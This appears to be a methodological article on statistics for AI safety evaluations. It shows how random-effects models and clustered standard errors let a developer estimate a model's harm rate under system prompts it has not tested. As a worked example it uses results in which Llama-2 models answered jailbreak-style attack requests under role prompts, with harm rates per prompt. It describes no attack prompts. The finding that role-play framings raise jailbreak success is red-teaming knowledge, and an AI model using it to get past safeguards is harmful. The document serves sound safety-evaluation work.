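# Estimating language model safety under untested system prompts with random-effects models

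## Treating system prompts as a sample: the question and the basic terms

Companies that build products on a large language model usually give it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. The company or person who writes the system prompt and deploys the model is the operator. A bank's system prompt might restrict the model to questions about accounts, while a games studio's might tell it to stay in character as a pirate captain. The developer that trained the model can test its safety under a few system prompts, but operators write far more than anyone can test. Random-effects models are statistical methods for this situation. An analyst treats the tested prompts as a sample from a larger population, estimates how much safety varies from one prompt to the next, and uses that variation to draw conclusions about untested prompts.

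Suppose a developer has tested a model under 15 system prompts, and a new customer is about to write a sixteenth. The developer wants to know how often the model will produce something harmful in that customer's product. Each test item, or request, is a user message, such as a question about how to make a poison. The model's reply is a response. A judge, either a person or another language model working from written criteria, labels each response. The harm rate is the share of responses labeled harmful under stated conditions, and the refusal rate is the share labeled refusals. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a model can answer a dangerous question with harmless generalities, which are neither harmful nor a refusal. The same statistics apply to both rates.

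### Four quantities behind one harm rate

An example with invented numbers shows why the developer's question is harder than it looks. The developer sends the same 200 requests under each of the 15 system prompts. Under thirteen of the prompts, the judge finds 2 harmful responses in 200, a rate of 1%. The other two prompts are for companion apps, in which the model plays a fictional friend, and under each the judge finds 32 harmful responses, or 16%. In total, the judge finds 90 harmful responses in 3,000, or 3%. The developer has also set a maximum harm rate of 5% for each product.

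| Quantity | Definition | Answer from these data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the tested prompts | The average of the 15 harm rates | 3%, give or take 0.6 of a percentage point |
| Mean over the target population | The weighted average of the harm rates under all the system prompts that matter to the developer | 3% if the test has the right mix of products; 1.5% or 6% under other plausible mixes |
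| Rate under one new prompt | The harm rate in the sixteenth customer's product | Probably near 1%, possibly near 16% |
| Share of prompts above the limit | The weighted fraction of the target population with a harm rate over 5% | 2 in 15, or 13%, with a very wide margin |

The mean over the 15 tested prompts describes only those prompts, and it is the easiest to estimate. The only source of error is that the model can respond differently to the same request on another run. With 3,000 responses, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about 0.3 of a percentage point, and more responses would bring it closer to zero.

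Before anyone can calculate a mean over the target population, the developer has to define which system prompts the conclusion should cover and how much weight each one carries. A natural weight is a prompt's share of all conversations. If companion apps account for one conversation in thirty, and the rates from the test hold for each kind of product, the mean is 1.5%. If they account for one in three, it is 6%, which is over the limit. Even with the right mix, chance affects this estimate more than it affects the mean over the tested prompts. A different 15 prompts might have included no companion apps and given a mean of 1%, or included five and given a mean of 6%. If the 15 were a random draw, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, more than four times the 0.3 points from the responses alone.

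No system prompt in the test had a harm rate of 3%, and the sixteenth probably won't have one either. If the developer knows nothing about the new customer, the forecast has to cover both 1% and 16%. Further testing would give a more precise estimate of how common each kind of product is, but it wouldn't reduce the difference between their harm rates.

The share of prompts above the limit depends on the limit as much as on the data. Two of the fifteen prompts exceed a limit of 5%, and none exceed a limit of 20%. Fifteen prompts are also too few to estimate the share precisely. If the prompts were a random draw, a standard 95% confidence interval for the population share would run from about 2% to about 40%. In addition, the definition concerns true rates, but the developer sees only observed ones. A prompt with a true rate of 4% will produce more than 10 harmful responses in 200, and so appear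 to exceed the 5% limit, in about 18% of tests.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Evaluators face the same ambiguity with test questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed it in February 2026 in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). *New Report*, NIST's web summary of the document, defines benchmark accuracy as a model's performance on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy as its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. The full document defines benchmark accuracy as performance "conditioned on a fixed benchmark".

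Both measures can be estimated by the proportion of correct answers, but the uncertainty of the estimate differs. Evaluators often compute a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. According to NIST, this gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Some questions are harder than others, which increases the standard deviation. This variation adds uncertainty to generalized accuracy, which concerns a larger universe of questions, because another benchmark would have contained different ones. It adds none to benchmark accuracy because the questions are fixed. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

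The same distinction applies almost unchanged to system prompts. The mean over the tested prompts corresponds to benchmark accuracy, and the mean over the target population corresponds to generalized accuracy. NIST's summary concerns questions, but extending it to prompts is a small step because the reasoning requires only a few tested members of a larger set and someone who wants a conclusion about the whole set. However, both of NIST's measures are averages, which don't meet every need. A customer launching one product needs the rate under one new prompt, and a regulator may care most about the share of prompts whose rate is above a limit.

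Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, spelled out the assumption beneath generalized accuracy. Miller, who works at the AI company Anthropic, supposes that someone drew the questions at random from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" super-population, and splits the score on each question into that question's own mean and a random remainder. For system prompts the split has one more step. Write 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. Then

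label = μ + u + e

where μ is the mean harm rate over the population of system prompts, u is the amount by which this particular prompt's rate departs from μ, and e is the departure of this single response from its own prompt's rate. If μ is 3% in the invented data, u is −2 points for thirteen of the prompts and +13 points for the two companion apps.

### Fixed effects, random effects and exchangeability

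An analyst can treat the u terms as fixed effects or as random effects. Fixed effects are fifteen separate numbers to estimate, with no claim about a sixteenth. Random effects are draws from a distribution whose spread the analyst estimates. The sixteenth customer's prompt is then one more draw from the same distribution, and the analyst can use the estimated spread to judge how far from μ it might land.

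Whether to treat system prompts as fixed or random depends partly on the question and partly on how the prompts were selected. If a developer asks whether the model is safer with the company's standard system prompt than with none, the difference between those two conditions is a fixed effect. Chang and Lane (2016), in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, a tutorial for psychologists, call an effect fixed if the experimenter chose the levels and random if the levels were selected at random, and hold that only a random effect gives a statistical basis for generalizing.

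The sampling frame is the list or generator from which the tested system prompts come, such as the developer's customer records or a language model instructed to write plausible examples. If the tested prompts are drawn at random from the frame, they do not differ systematically from the untested prompts in it. They may still differ systematically from prompts outside the frame, and the frame may poorly represent the prompts in use.

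Statisticians call this equal footing exchangeability. Tested and untested prompts are exchangeable if nothing the analyst knows before seeing any data distinguishes them. The sixteen prompts here are exchangeable if the developer would have had no reason to change the forecast had a different prompt been left out of the test. Exchangeable prompts can have very different rates, such as 1% and 16%, provided nobody could have predicted which prompts would have the higher rates. In the invented data, somebody could have predicted this. Once the developer knows that the new customer runs a companion app, the thirteen ordinary prompts are no longer a fair guide. The sensible assumption is then exchangeability among companion apps, and the test contains only two of those.

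### From sampled words to sampled prompts

Psychologists had this argument long before language models existed. In 1973 Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, published *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. Researchers in his field would show volunteers a selection of words and draw a conclusion about words in general. In *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, a summary of his research, Clark explains that scientists sampled items, such as words, as well as participants, but calculated as if they had sampled only the participants. He writes that the resulting claims are "not just false but often wildly exaggerated".

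Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, illustrate the mistake with two titles for the same imaginary brain-imaging paper. In the first title, a brain region responds more to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak". In the second, it responds more to nouns than to verbs. Nearly every researcher would prefer the second title, but an analysis that treats the six words as fixed supports only the first.

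The exaggeration gets worse when an experiment adds subjects without adding stimuli. Suppose people read nouns and verbs equally fast, but an experimenter happens to pick ten slightly easy nouns and ten slightly hard verbs. With a dozen volunteers, noise may hide the accidental difference, but with ten thousand, the analysis yields a highly significant difference between nouns and verbs that does not exist. Chang and Lane credit Clark with the general result that if the analysis ignores variation among the stimuli, the probability of a false positive approaches 1 as the number of subjects increases. In a safety test, the system prompts correspond to the words and the responses to the volunteers. A developer who compares two kinds of product under a handful of system prompts each can make almost any accidental difference significant by collecting more responses.

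Chang and Lane's example is an invented taste test in which three people rate three flavours of ice cream and three others rate three flavours of cake. In one version, the flavours hardly differ within each food: the ice creams average 6.33, 6.33 and 6.00, and the cakes 4.00, 4.00 and 4.33. In the other, the ice creams average 8.00, 5.33 and 5.33, and the cakes 2.00, 2.33 and 8.00. Each person's mean rating is the same in both versions, so comparing those means shows the same advantage for ice cream, with a p-value of 0.024. A mixed-effects model that includes a random effect for flavour gives a p-value of 0.024 in the even version and 0.384 in the uneven one. Because one cake flavour in the uneven version is so much more popular than the others, a different choice of flavours might have reversed the result.

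Using the same items on both sides of a comparison does not solve the problem. Chang and Lane pair the same three flavours with both foods. In a version where the better food changes with the flavour, an analysis of each person's mean gives a significant preference (p = 0.001), but the mixed-effects model does not (p = 0.18). The same problem arises when two language models are tested under the same 15 system prompts, whenever one model does worse than the other under some prompts and better under others.

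Judd, Westfall and Kenny brought the argument to social psychology in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012). In experiments on implicit attitudes, for instance, researchers show participants photographs of particular Black and White people and draw conclusions about responses to Black and White people in general. Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects model with crossed random factors, in which participants and photographs each have a random effect. A safety test that runs every request under every system prompt has the same crossed structure, since the requests are a sample too.

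Westfall and colleagues reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 used multiple stimuli and were clearly meant to generalize beyond them. They knew of no such experiment whose analysis included random effects for both participants and stimuli. In their simulations with moderate variation among stimuli, the correct model, which includes both, reduced the apparent strength of an effect by an average of 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. Testing many responses under a few system prompts corresponds to the second design, and is easier to run than testing a few responses under many prompts.

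Tal Yarkoni, who co-wrote that paper, later broadened the criticism in a preprint called *The Generalizability Crisis*. As he summarizes it in *Induction is not optional (if you're using inferential statistics)*, a claim in words and the statistical test behind it must refer to roughly the same set of hypothetical observations, and most tests in psychology fail that condition. "The model is safe in customers' products" is a claim about thousands of system prompts, but an error bar that reflects only the randomness of responses under 15 of them covers only those 15. The same criticism applies to a test with one judge and requests in one language. It has a sample of one on each of those dimensions, so no statistical model can estimate from it how much results vary across judges or languages.

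The developer chose the 15 system prompts deliberately, perhaps to cover the main industries or because a few looked dangerous. This is the main objection to treating them as a random sample, and by Chang and Lane's definition their effects are fixed. Using random effects for a chosen set requires assuming exchangeability, which the data cannot establish and which a critic can challenge by naming a relevant difference. If the developer included the companion apps because they looked dangerous, the test probably overstates the mean for ordinary customers. If the developer chose 15 tidy, professional texts, it probably understates both the mean and the spread.

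A developer who uses fixed effects still has to make an assumption when deciding whether the test results are good enough to let the sixteenth customer launch a product. A developer who approves the launch because the estimate is 3%, give or take 0.6, is assuming that the new prompt will behave like the average of the fifteen tested prompts, but none of those fifteen did in the invented data. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption, and it lets the forecast account for the differences among the tested prompts.

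## Standard errors that count system prompts instead of responses

In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew the system prompts for one experiment from a list instead of choosing them deliberately. Their sampling frame was a public collection of role prompts, which are user-shared instructions telling a model to act as, for example, a translator or a math teacher. They kept prompts of 50 to 136 words that could serve as a system prompt, and excluded those that had blanks to fill in, named particular brands or companies, or called for a language other than English. They drew 15 at random from the 51 that remained.

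Under each of the 15 prompts, Park and colleagues sent the same 50 attack requests to two open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and the larger Llama-2-13B. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero, so that repeating a request should give the same response. GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as harmful. On a validation set of 100 responses, its classifications matched the majority of three human annotators 92% of the time. Both models date from 2023 and are far behind current ones, so the results are only an illustration here. The results also apply only to attack requests, since the researchers recorded no harmful responses when they asked harmful questions without an attack.

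| System prompt | Harm rate, Llama-2-7B | Harm rate, Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing Coach | 86% | 48% |
| Data Analyst | 74% | 12% |
| Virtualization Expert | 70% | 18% |
| Lead Data Analyst | 68% | 18% |
| Frontend Developer | 68% | 6% |
| RPG Game Master | 66% | 44% |
| EdTech Developer | 64% | 16% |
| QA Automation Engineer | 60% | 20% |
| Wildlife Narrator | 52% | 28% |
| English Tutor | 52% | 18% |
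| Resume Editor | 40% | 20% |
| Philosophy Tutor | 24% | 64% |
| Backend Engineer | 22% | 14% |
| Performance Engineer | 20% | 4% |
| Executive Assistant | 10% | 38% |
| **Mean of the 15** | **51.7%** | **24.5%** |
| Default condition | 2% | 14% |

In the default condition, 7B looks like the safer model. Under 13 of the 15 role prompts, it is the more harmful one.

### From shared prompts to a clustered standard error

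Each model gave 750 responses under the role prompts. The usual standard error for a proportion, √(p(1 − p)/N), is 1.8 points for 7B and 1.6 points for 13B. This naive standard error would be correct if each response came from its own independently drawn system prompt, but 50 responses share each prompt, and they resemble one another. For 13B, 32 of the 50 responses under the Philosophy Tutor prompt were harmful, compared with 2 of the 50 under Performance Engineer. After reading ten responses under either prompt, an evaluator could make a fair guess about the eleventh, so the eleventh adds less information than a response under a new prompt would.

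The size of the effect follows from the rule for the variance of a sum, which equals the sum of the individual variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Suppose there are C prompts with n responses each, N = C × n in all, and a single response has variance σ². Two responses under different prompts have zero covariance, because the evaluator drew the prompts independently. Two responses under the same prompt share that prompt's deviation from the mean, so their covariance is the between-prompt variance. As a share of σ², this is the intraclass correlation, ρ. The sum contains N variances and N(n − 1) ordered pairs that share a prompt. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the mean:

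variance of the mean = (σ²/N) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The formula multiplies the naive variance by the design effect (the term in brackets), which is the factor by which clustering inflates that variance. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the formula to the survey statistician Kish. Park and colleagues' data have 750 variances and 36,750 pairs for each model, so even a weak correlation has a large effect on the total.

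Miller gives a formula that estimates the same quantity directly from the scores. He developed it for test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. With system prompts as the groups, it is

SE² = SE²(naive) + (1/N²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where s is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, s̄ is the overall mean, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses that share a prompt. Two harmful responses under one prompt contribute a positive product, as do two harmless ones, while a mixed pair contributes a negative product. If responses under the same prompt were no more alike than others, the products would roughly cancel and leave the naive error. If all the responses under each prompt were identical, each prompt would count as a single observation.

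With equal numbers of responses per prompt, the formula becomes much simpler. The deviations under one prompt add up to n times the difference between that prompt's rate and the mean, and the n then cancels:

SE = √[Σ (prompt's rate − mean)²] / C

This gives 5.8 points for 7B and 4.2 for 13B. Both figures are slightly too low, because the 15 rates lie closer to their own mean than to the population mean. Multiplying by √(15/14) corrects this and gives 6.0 and 4.3. Dividing the standard deviation of the 15 harm rates (23.1 points for 7B and 16.8 for 13B) by √15 gives the same result. The clustered standard error therefore treats the data as 15 observations, each of which is an average.

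Miller's formula doesn't require an explicit model of how prompts differ. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares it with a random-effects model in which every member of a group shares one random deviation. When that model is correct, both approaches recover the same covariance. When responses are more alike in some groups than in others, Miller's formula still estimates the right variance, while the random-effects model approximates by pooling the groups into a single between-group variance.

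Miller measured how much clustering mattered on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models. The table sets his ratios beside those from the role prompts.

| Data | What the members of a cluster share | Clustered error ÷ naive error |
|---|---|---|
| RACE-H, reading comprehension | A passage | 1.10 |
| MGSM, school mathematics | A problem, translated into several languages | 1.88 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | A passage | 3.05 |
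| Role prompts, 13B | A system prompt | 2.76 |
| Role prompts, 7B | A system prompt | 3.27 |

RACE-H and DROP both consist of questions about passages, but their ratios differ. An evaluator therefore has to calculate the ratio for each data set rather than infer it from the kind of test.

### The design effect and the effective number of responses

The variance of 13B's 15 observed rates is 0.0283 on the probability scale. Part of this is sampling error, because each rate comes from only 50 responses. Subtracting that part (0.0032) leaves a between-prompt variance of 0.0250. The average variance of single responses around their own prompt's rate is 0.1620. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.0250/(0.0250 + 0.1620), or 0.13.

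| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Design effect | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| Effective number of responses, out of 750 | 71 | 99 |
| Naive 95% interval for the mean | 48.2% to 55.3% | 21.5% to 27.6% |
| Clustered 95% interval, with t quantile | 38.9% to 64.5% | 15.2% to 33.8% |

The effective number of responses is the actual number divided by the design effect. 13B's 750 responses estimate the population mean about as precisely as 99 responses that each came from a different randomly drawn prompt. If the clustered standard errors are right, the naive intervals would contain the population mean only about 52% of the time for 13B and 45% for 7B.

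Even a small intraclass correlation, such as 0.13, can matter because the design effect multiplies it by one less than the number of responses per prompt, here 49. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that very small correlations can cause large errors when clusters are large. A correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of only 1.5 with 50 responses per prompt, but 11 with 1,000. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers always to report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation, so that readers can work out the design effect.

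*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 responses to each of 120 test items and found that treating the responses as independent overstated precision more than fivefold. It also explains that counting items instead of responses would overstate the uncertainty in comparisons among its four models. Each model answered every item, so differences between items affected all the models alike and largely canceled out. Miller recommends analyzing differences between models item by item for the same reason.

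This advantage depends on the same items being hard for both models, and the two Llama models do not have trouble with the same system prompts. 13B has its highest harm rate under the Philosophy Tutor prompt, while 7B has one of its lowest. Across the 15 prompts, the correlation between the two models' rates is −0.09. The mean difference is 27.2 points. Its standard error is 7.7 points when calculated from the 15 paired differences, slightly more than the 7.4 points from treating each model as having its own set of prompts. The naive calculation gives 2.4 points. The data still support the conclusion that 7B is more harmful on average under role prompts of this kind, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 44 points.

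### Why a small number of prompts leads to overconfidence

The clustered standard error is itself an estimate, based here on 15 harm rates, one per system prompt. If harm rates were normally distributed, a sample standard deviation of 16.8 points would be compatible with a true value between 12.3 and 26.5, so the correct standard error could be anywhere from 3.2 to 6.8 rather than the estimated 4.3. Multiplying the estimate by 1.96, the usual figure for a 95% interval, treats it as exact. Even with normally distributed rates and equal numbers of responses per prompt, intervals calculated with Miller's formula and 1.96 miss the population mean about 8% of the time with 15 prompts and 15% of the time with five.

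The simplest remedy is to multiply the clustered standard error by √(C/(C − 1)) and use a quantile of the t distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom. For 15 prompts, the quantile is 2.14, which gives the clustered intervals in the table above. In the ideal case, the error rate then returns to 5%.

*GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters and puts the actual error rate of nominal 5% tests at 8% to 12% with 11 to 20 clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues reject any fixed minimum. They consider inference with the t distribution fairly reliable with 20 clusters in favorable cases, but say it can fail with 200 or more in unfavorable ones. Differences among the clusters matter as much as their number. In one set of simulations they describe, half of the sample belonged to a single cluster, and tests that should have given false positives 5% of the time gave them nearly 50% of the time.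 An evaluator who collected half of all responses under the company's standard system prompt would create the same imbalance.

Clustered standard errors can be unreliable when one side of a comparison has very few clusters. If only one cluster receives a treatment, the standard error of its effect can easily be too small by a factor of five or more. The problem eases as the number of treated clusters grows, but a developer who compares two companion apps with thirteen other products still has only two clusters on one side.

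MacKinnon and colleagues describe three versions of the small-sample correction, of which the jackknife tends to give the most reliable tests. The analyst leaves out one cluster at a time, recalculates the estimate, and derives the standard error from how much the estimate changes. For a plain mean with clusters of equal size, all three versions give the same standard error, which is 4.3 points for 13B. They differ when cluster sizes are unequal or the analysis includes other variables. The jackknife also shows which prompts have the most influence. Without the Philosophy Tutor prompt, 13B's mean falls from 24.5% to 21.7%, and the standard deviation of the rates falls from 16.8 to 13.3 points.

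MacKinnon and colleagues recommend checking almost every analysis with a further method, the wild cluster bootstrap, which replaces the t distribution with one built from the data. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether 13B's mean over the population of role prompts could equal its default rate of 14%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Subtract 14 from each of the 15 harm rates.
2. Flip a coin for each prompt, and on tails reverse the sign of its deviation. All the responses under a prompt move together, which preserves their correlation.
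3. Calculate the t-statistic for this artificial sample, in which any departure from 14% is due to chance.
4. Repeat many times, and count how often the artificial t-statistic is at least as large as the real one, ignoring its sign.

With 15 prompts there are 32,768 combinations of signs, so the analyst can check them all. In 904 of them, or 2.8%, the t-statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The t distribution gives almost the same p-value, 0.029. For this set of attack requests, this is fair evidence that role prompts of this kind raise 13B's average harm rate above its default.

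Software for language model evaluation often uses a simpler bootstrap that draws whole clusters with replacement. Chandrahas (2026) provides a function for this in *evalci*. The method accounts for correlation within clusters but doesn't correct for having few clusters. Applied to 13B's 15 rates, it gives a standard error of about 4.2 points, as low as the one from Miller's uncorrected formula. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tests bootstrap confidence intervals in simulations and warns against using them for small evaluations. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 test items. Park and colleagues' sample just meets that minimum if system prompts are the independent units.

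None of these corrections can account for a kind of prompt that the sample lacks. If companion apps, the harmful products in the earlier invented example, account for 2 in 15 of the population's prompts, a random sample of 15 prompts will contain none about 12% of the time. The developer would then see 15 rates near 1% and calculate a clustered standard error near zero, so multiplying it by a larger quantile would barely widen the confidence interval.

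### When clustering is warranted

*When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) argues that the decision to cluster depends on how the researcher selected the sample and assigned the treatments. Correlation among responses is not in itself a reason to cluster. The paper also shows that unnecessary clustering can make standard errors much too large. In its example, which uses US census records for 2.6 million people to estimate the relationship between college attendance and earnings, clustering by state makes the standard error about 23 times as large. But the data already include every state, so there are no unseen states to generalize to, and the paper's corrected standard error is only about three times the unclustered one.

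By the same reasoning, the standard error for system prompts depends on which prompts the conclusion covers. If it covers only these 15 prompts and 50 requests, at temperature zero, then 13B's mean is 24.5% with no sampling error, although GPT-4 may still have mislabeled some responses. If it covers all 51 eligible prompts, survey statisticians would multiply the standard error by √(1 − 15/51), because the evaluator has already tested 29% of them. This reduces it from 4.3 to 3.6 points for 13B and from 6.0 to 5.0 for 7B. If the conclusion covers a much larger population of similar prompts, the full 4.3 and 6.0 apply.

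The choice between these figures depends on what fraction of the population's clusters the sample includes. Abadie and colleagues point out that the sample contains no information about this fraction, so it has to come from elsewhere. The choice is clearer when an evaluator compares types of prompt, such as technical and creative roles, because every response under a given prompt belongs to the same type. Abadie and colleagues call this clustered assignment, and it requires clustering the standard errors by prompt even when the individual responses are a random sample.

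### Two-way clustering for shared requests

Park and colleagues sent the same 50 requests under every prompt, so the responses also form 50 clusters of 15, one for each request. An unusually effective request raises the harm rate under many prompts at once. Clustering by prompt ignores this, which is correct if the conclusion concerns only these requests. If the 50 requests are meant to represent a larger population of attacks, the standard error has to account for variation in the selection of both requests and prompts.

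Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, proposed a variance estimator for data with two overlapping sets of clusters. In this case, the analyst calculates the variance of the mean three times and combines the results:

two-way variance = variance clustered by prompt + variance clustered by request − naive variance

The first two terms both include each response's own variance, so the analyst subtracts it once. The last term is the naive variance because each combination of prompt and request has only one response. With several responses per combination, the last term would be the variance clustered by combination. MacKinnon and colleagues note that the subtraction can produce an impossible negative variance, and that some analysts therefore omit the last term, which is valid in large samples under certain assumptions.

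*Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, used two-way clustering for similarly structured data, which paired each of up to 2,700 invented biographies with up to 116 survey questions. The large effects of ideology remained statistically significant with the wider standard errors, but several small effects of race and age did not.

Park and colleagues' table gives one harm rate per prompt but not which requests succeeded, so a reader can calculate an upper limit on the request term but not its exact value. The term is largest if the requests have the same order of effectiveness under every prompt, so that the 2 requests that succeed with 13B under Performance Engineer also succeed under all the others, and so on up to the 32 that succeed under Philosophy Tutor. In that case, the standard error clustered by request is 4.5 points, and the two-way standard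 error is √(4.3² + 4.5² − 1.6²), or 6.0 points. The same calculation gives 7.6 for 7B. If the requests differ only by chance, the two-way errors stay near 4.3 for 13B and 6.0 for 7B. A conclusion about other attack requests as well as other role prompts therefore has a standard error of roughly 4 to 6 points for 13B and 6 to 8 for 7B. Finding where it falls in those ranges would require the individual labels.

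## Separating the sources of variation in a safety score

A clustered standard error accounts for differences between system prompts but doesn't show what causes them. Under the Philosophy Tutor prompt, 64% of Llama-2-13B's responses were harmful, compared with an average of 24.5%. The role may make the model less likely to refuse, or the effect may come only from this phrasing of the role. The role may also have a larger effect on certain requests, or GPT-4, which judged the responses, may be more likely to rate philosophical answers as harmful. A developer planning the next test needs to know which of these sources matter, because more roles, phrasings, requests and judges each reduce a different error.

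### One label as a sum of effects

An additive model extends the earlier split of a label into a mean, a prompt effect and a remainder:

label = μ + S + W + R + SR + J + e

| Term | Source of variation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S | The role or task in the system prompt | Storytelling roles raise the harm rate for most requests |
| W | The wording of that role | One paraphrase is riskier than another |
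| R | The request | Some attacks succeed under almost any system prompt |
| SR | The interaction of system prompt and request | An attack succeeds only when the model plays a tutor |
| J | The judge | One judge labels more responses harmful than another does |
| e | Repeated sampling | The model refuses on one run and complies on the next |

If the mean harm rate is 25%, a role adds 20 points, its wording adds 5 and an effective request adds 30, the sum predicts harmful responses in 80% of runs. If the true rate for that combination is 95%, the interaction accounts for the other 15 points. For extreme combinations, the sum can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. Models on the log-odds scale avoid this.

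If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the variance of a single label. The mean of many labels is more precise, but each component shrinks only with the number of different levels in the test. For s roles in w wordings each, r requests sent under every prompt, j judges who label everything, and N responses in total:

variance of the mean = σ²(S)/s + σ²(W)/(sw) + σ²(R)/r + σ²(SR)/(sr) + σ²(J)/j + σ²(e)/N

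Judges can also interact with system prompts and requests, and the analyst divides the variance components for these interactions by the number of different combinations. Repeating the same test increases only N, so it reduces only the last term.

### What a design can and cannot separate

Two factors are crossed if the test includes every combination of their levels. Park and colleagues crossed 15 role prompts with 50 requests. A factor is nested in another if each of its levels occurs with only one level of the other. Wordings are nested in roles, because a paraphrase of the Philosophy Tutor prompt can't also be a paraphrase of the Resume Editor prompt.

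| Design | What the analyst can separate | What stays merged |
|---|---|---|
| Every request once under every prompt, one judge | Prompts from requests | Interaction with noise; role with wording; judge with the overall mean |
| The same, with several runs per combination | Also the interaction from noise | Role with wording; judge with the overall mean |
| Different requests under each prompt, one run each | Prompts from everything that varies within them | Requests, interaction and noise |
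| Several wordings of each role | Roles from wordings | Whatever the rest of the design merges |
| Several judges for every response | Judges, and their interactions with prompts and requests | Whatever the rest of the design merges |

With only one response per combination of system prompt and request, the interaction between them can't be separated from noise. If the prompt and request effects predict a harm rate of 80% and the single response is harmless, the request may be ineffective under that prompt, or the model may have happened to refuse on that run. Telling these apart requires repeated runs of the same combination. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, crossed four factors when they had language models rate school lessons, and their four-way interaction can't be separated from noise for the same reason. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had each judge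 score everything three times because noise can't be estimated from a single run.

Combining the interaction and the noise into one component doesn't affect the standard error of the mean when each combination is run once, because both are divided by the same number. Separating them matters when the developer is deciding whether to pay for more runs per combination, which would reduce the noise but leave the interaction unchanged.

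### From mean squares to variance components

The classic way to estimate the components uses mean squares, which measure how far averages differ. The 15 role prompts and the two Llama models form a small crossed design, with one harm rate per combination:

1. Average each prompt's harm rate over the two models. The variance of the 15 averages is 186 squared percentage points. Multiplying by 2, the number of rates in each average, gives a mean square for prompts of 373.
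2. Remove the prompt and model averages from every rate. The remainder has a mean square of 445.
3. In expectation, the mean square for prompts equals the residual variance plus twice the prompt component. Solving for the component gives (373 − 445)/2, or −36.

A true variance can't be negative, but its estimate can be negative when the true value is small. Here the estimate is negative because the two models' rates are slightly negatively correlated. Analysts usually report such an estimate as zero. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) solves for all 31 effects in a design with five crossed factors. It keeps negative values while calculating the other components and sets them to zero only in the final results.

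The residual variance of 445 combines the prompt-by-model interaction with sampling error, which accounts for at most about 37 of it. For a similar problem, *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) divides the interaction component by the sum of the interaction component and the model's own component. A ratio near 1 means that a result is specific to the pairing of model and measuring instrument. The equivalent ratio for the role prompts is 1, so knowing which prompts were riskiest for 7B would not help a developer predict which are riskiest for 13B.

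Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) is the usual method in current software. It finds the variances that make the data most probable, after adjusting for having also estimated the mean and any other fixed effects. Ordinary maximum likelihood does not make this adjustment, so it underestimates the variances, much as dividing by 15 instead of 14 does when calculating the variance of 15 values. With complete, balanced data and no negative estimates, REML and mean squares give the same answer. REML also works when some combinations are missing or the numbers of responses are unequal.

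### Generalizability theory

In the 1960s, the educational psychologist Lee Cronbach and his colleagues built a theory of measurement on this arithmetic, called generalizability theory. It assesses how well a score from one set of conditions, such as a particular exam and examiner, represents the average over all acceptable conditions. Brennan traces the theory to classical test theory and the analysis of variance in his teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, and describes its purpose as disentangling multiple sources of error.

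The method first estimates the variance components in a generalizability study, then uses them in a decision study to predict the error of untried designs. Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam developed this method for measurements with two independent sources of variation, such as task and rater.

Brennan's *Generalizability Theory and Performance Assessment* gives an example in which raters score people's work on several tasks. The largest variance component is the person-by-task interaction (0.493), which exceeds the variance between people (0.298). Raters hardly differ in overall severity (0.003). Adding tasks therefore improves reliability more than adding raters does. Ten tasks with one rater each give a reliability of 0.82 (on a scale from 0 to 1) with 10 ratings per person, while five tasks with three raters each give 0.73 with 15 ratings.

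The theory also distinguishes relative from absolute error. A developer comparing two system prompts under the same judge can ignore that judge's general severity, because it affects both harm rates equally. Only the judge's interactions with the prompts cause relative error. A developer who wants to know whether a harm rate is below 5% must also account for the judge's severity, because it adds to absolute error.

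Whether a component of variation counts as error depends on the purpose of the analysis. Differences between system prompts make the estimate of the population mean less certain, but a developer looking for the riskiest prompts wants to measure those differences.

### Ten wordings of five personalities

Park and colleagues ran a nested test that separates what a system prompt asks for from how it is phrased. They began with five system prompts, each giving the model a personality based on one of the "Big Five" traits from psychology. GPT-4o wrote 20 paraphrases of each prompt, replacing words with synonyms while keeping the number and order of the sentences. The researchers kept ten per personality that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. They sent Llama-2-13B the same 50 attack requests under every version.

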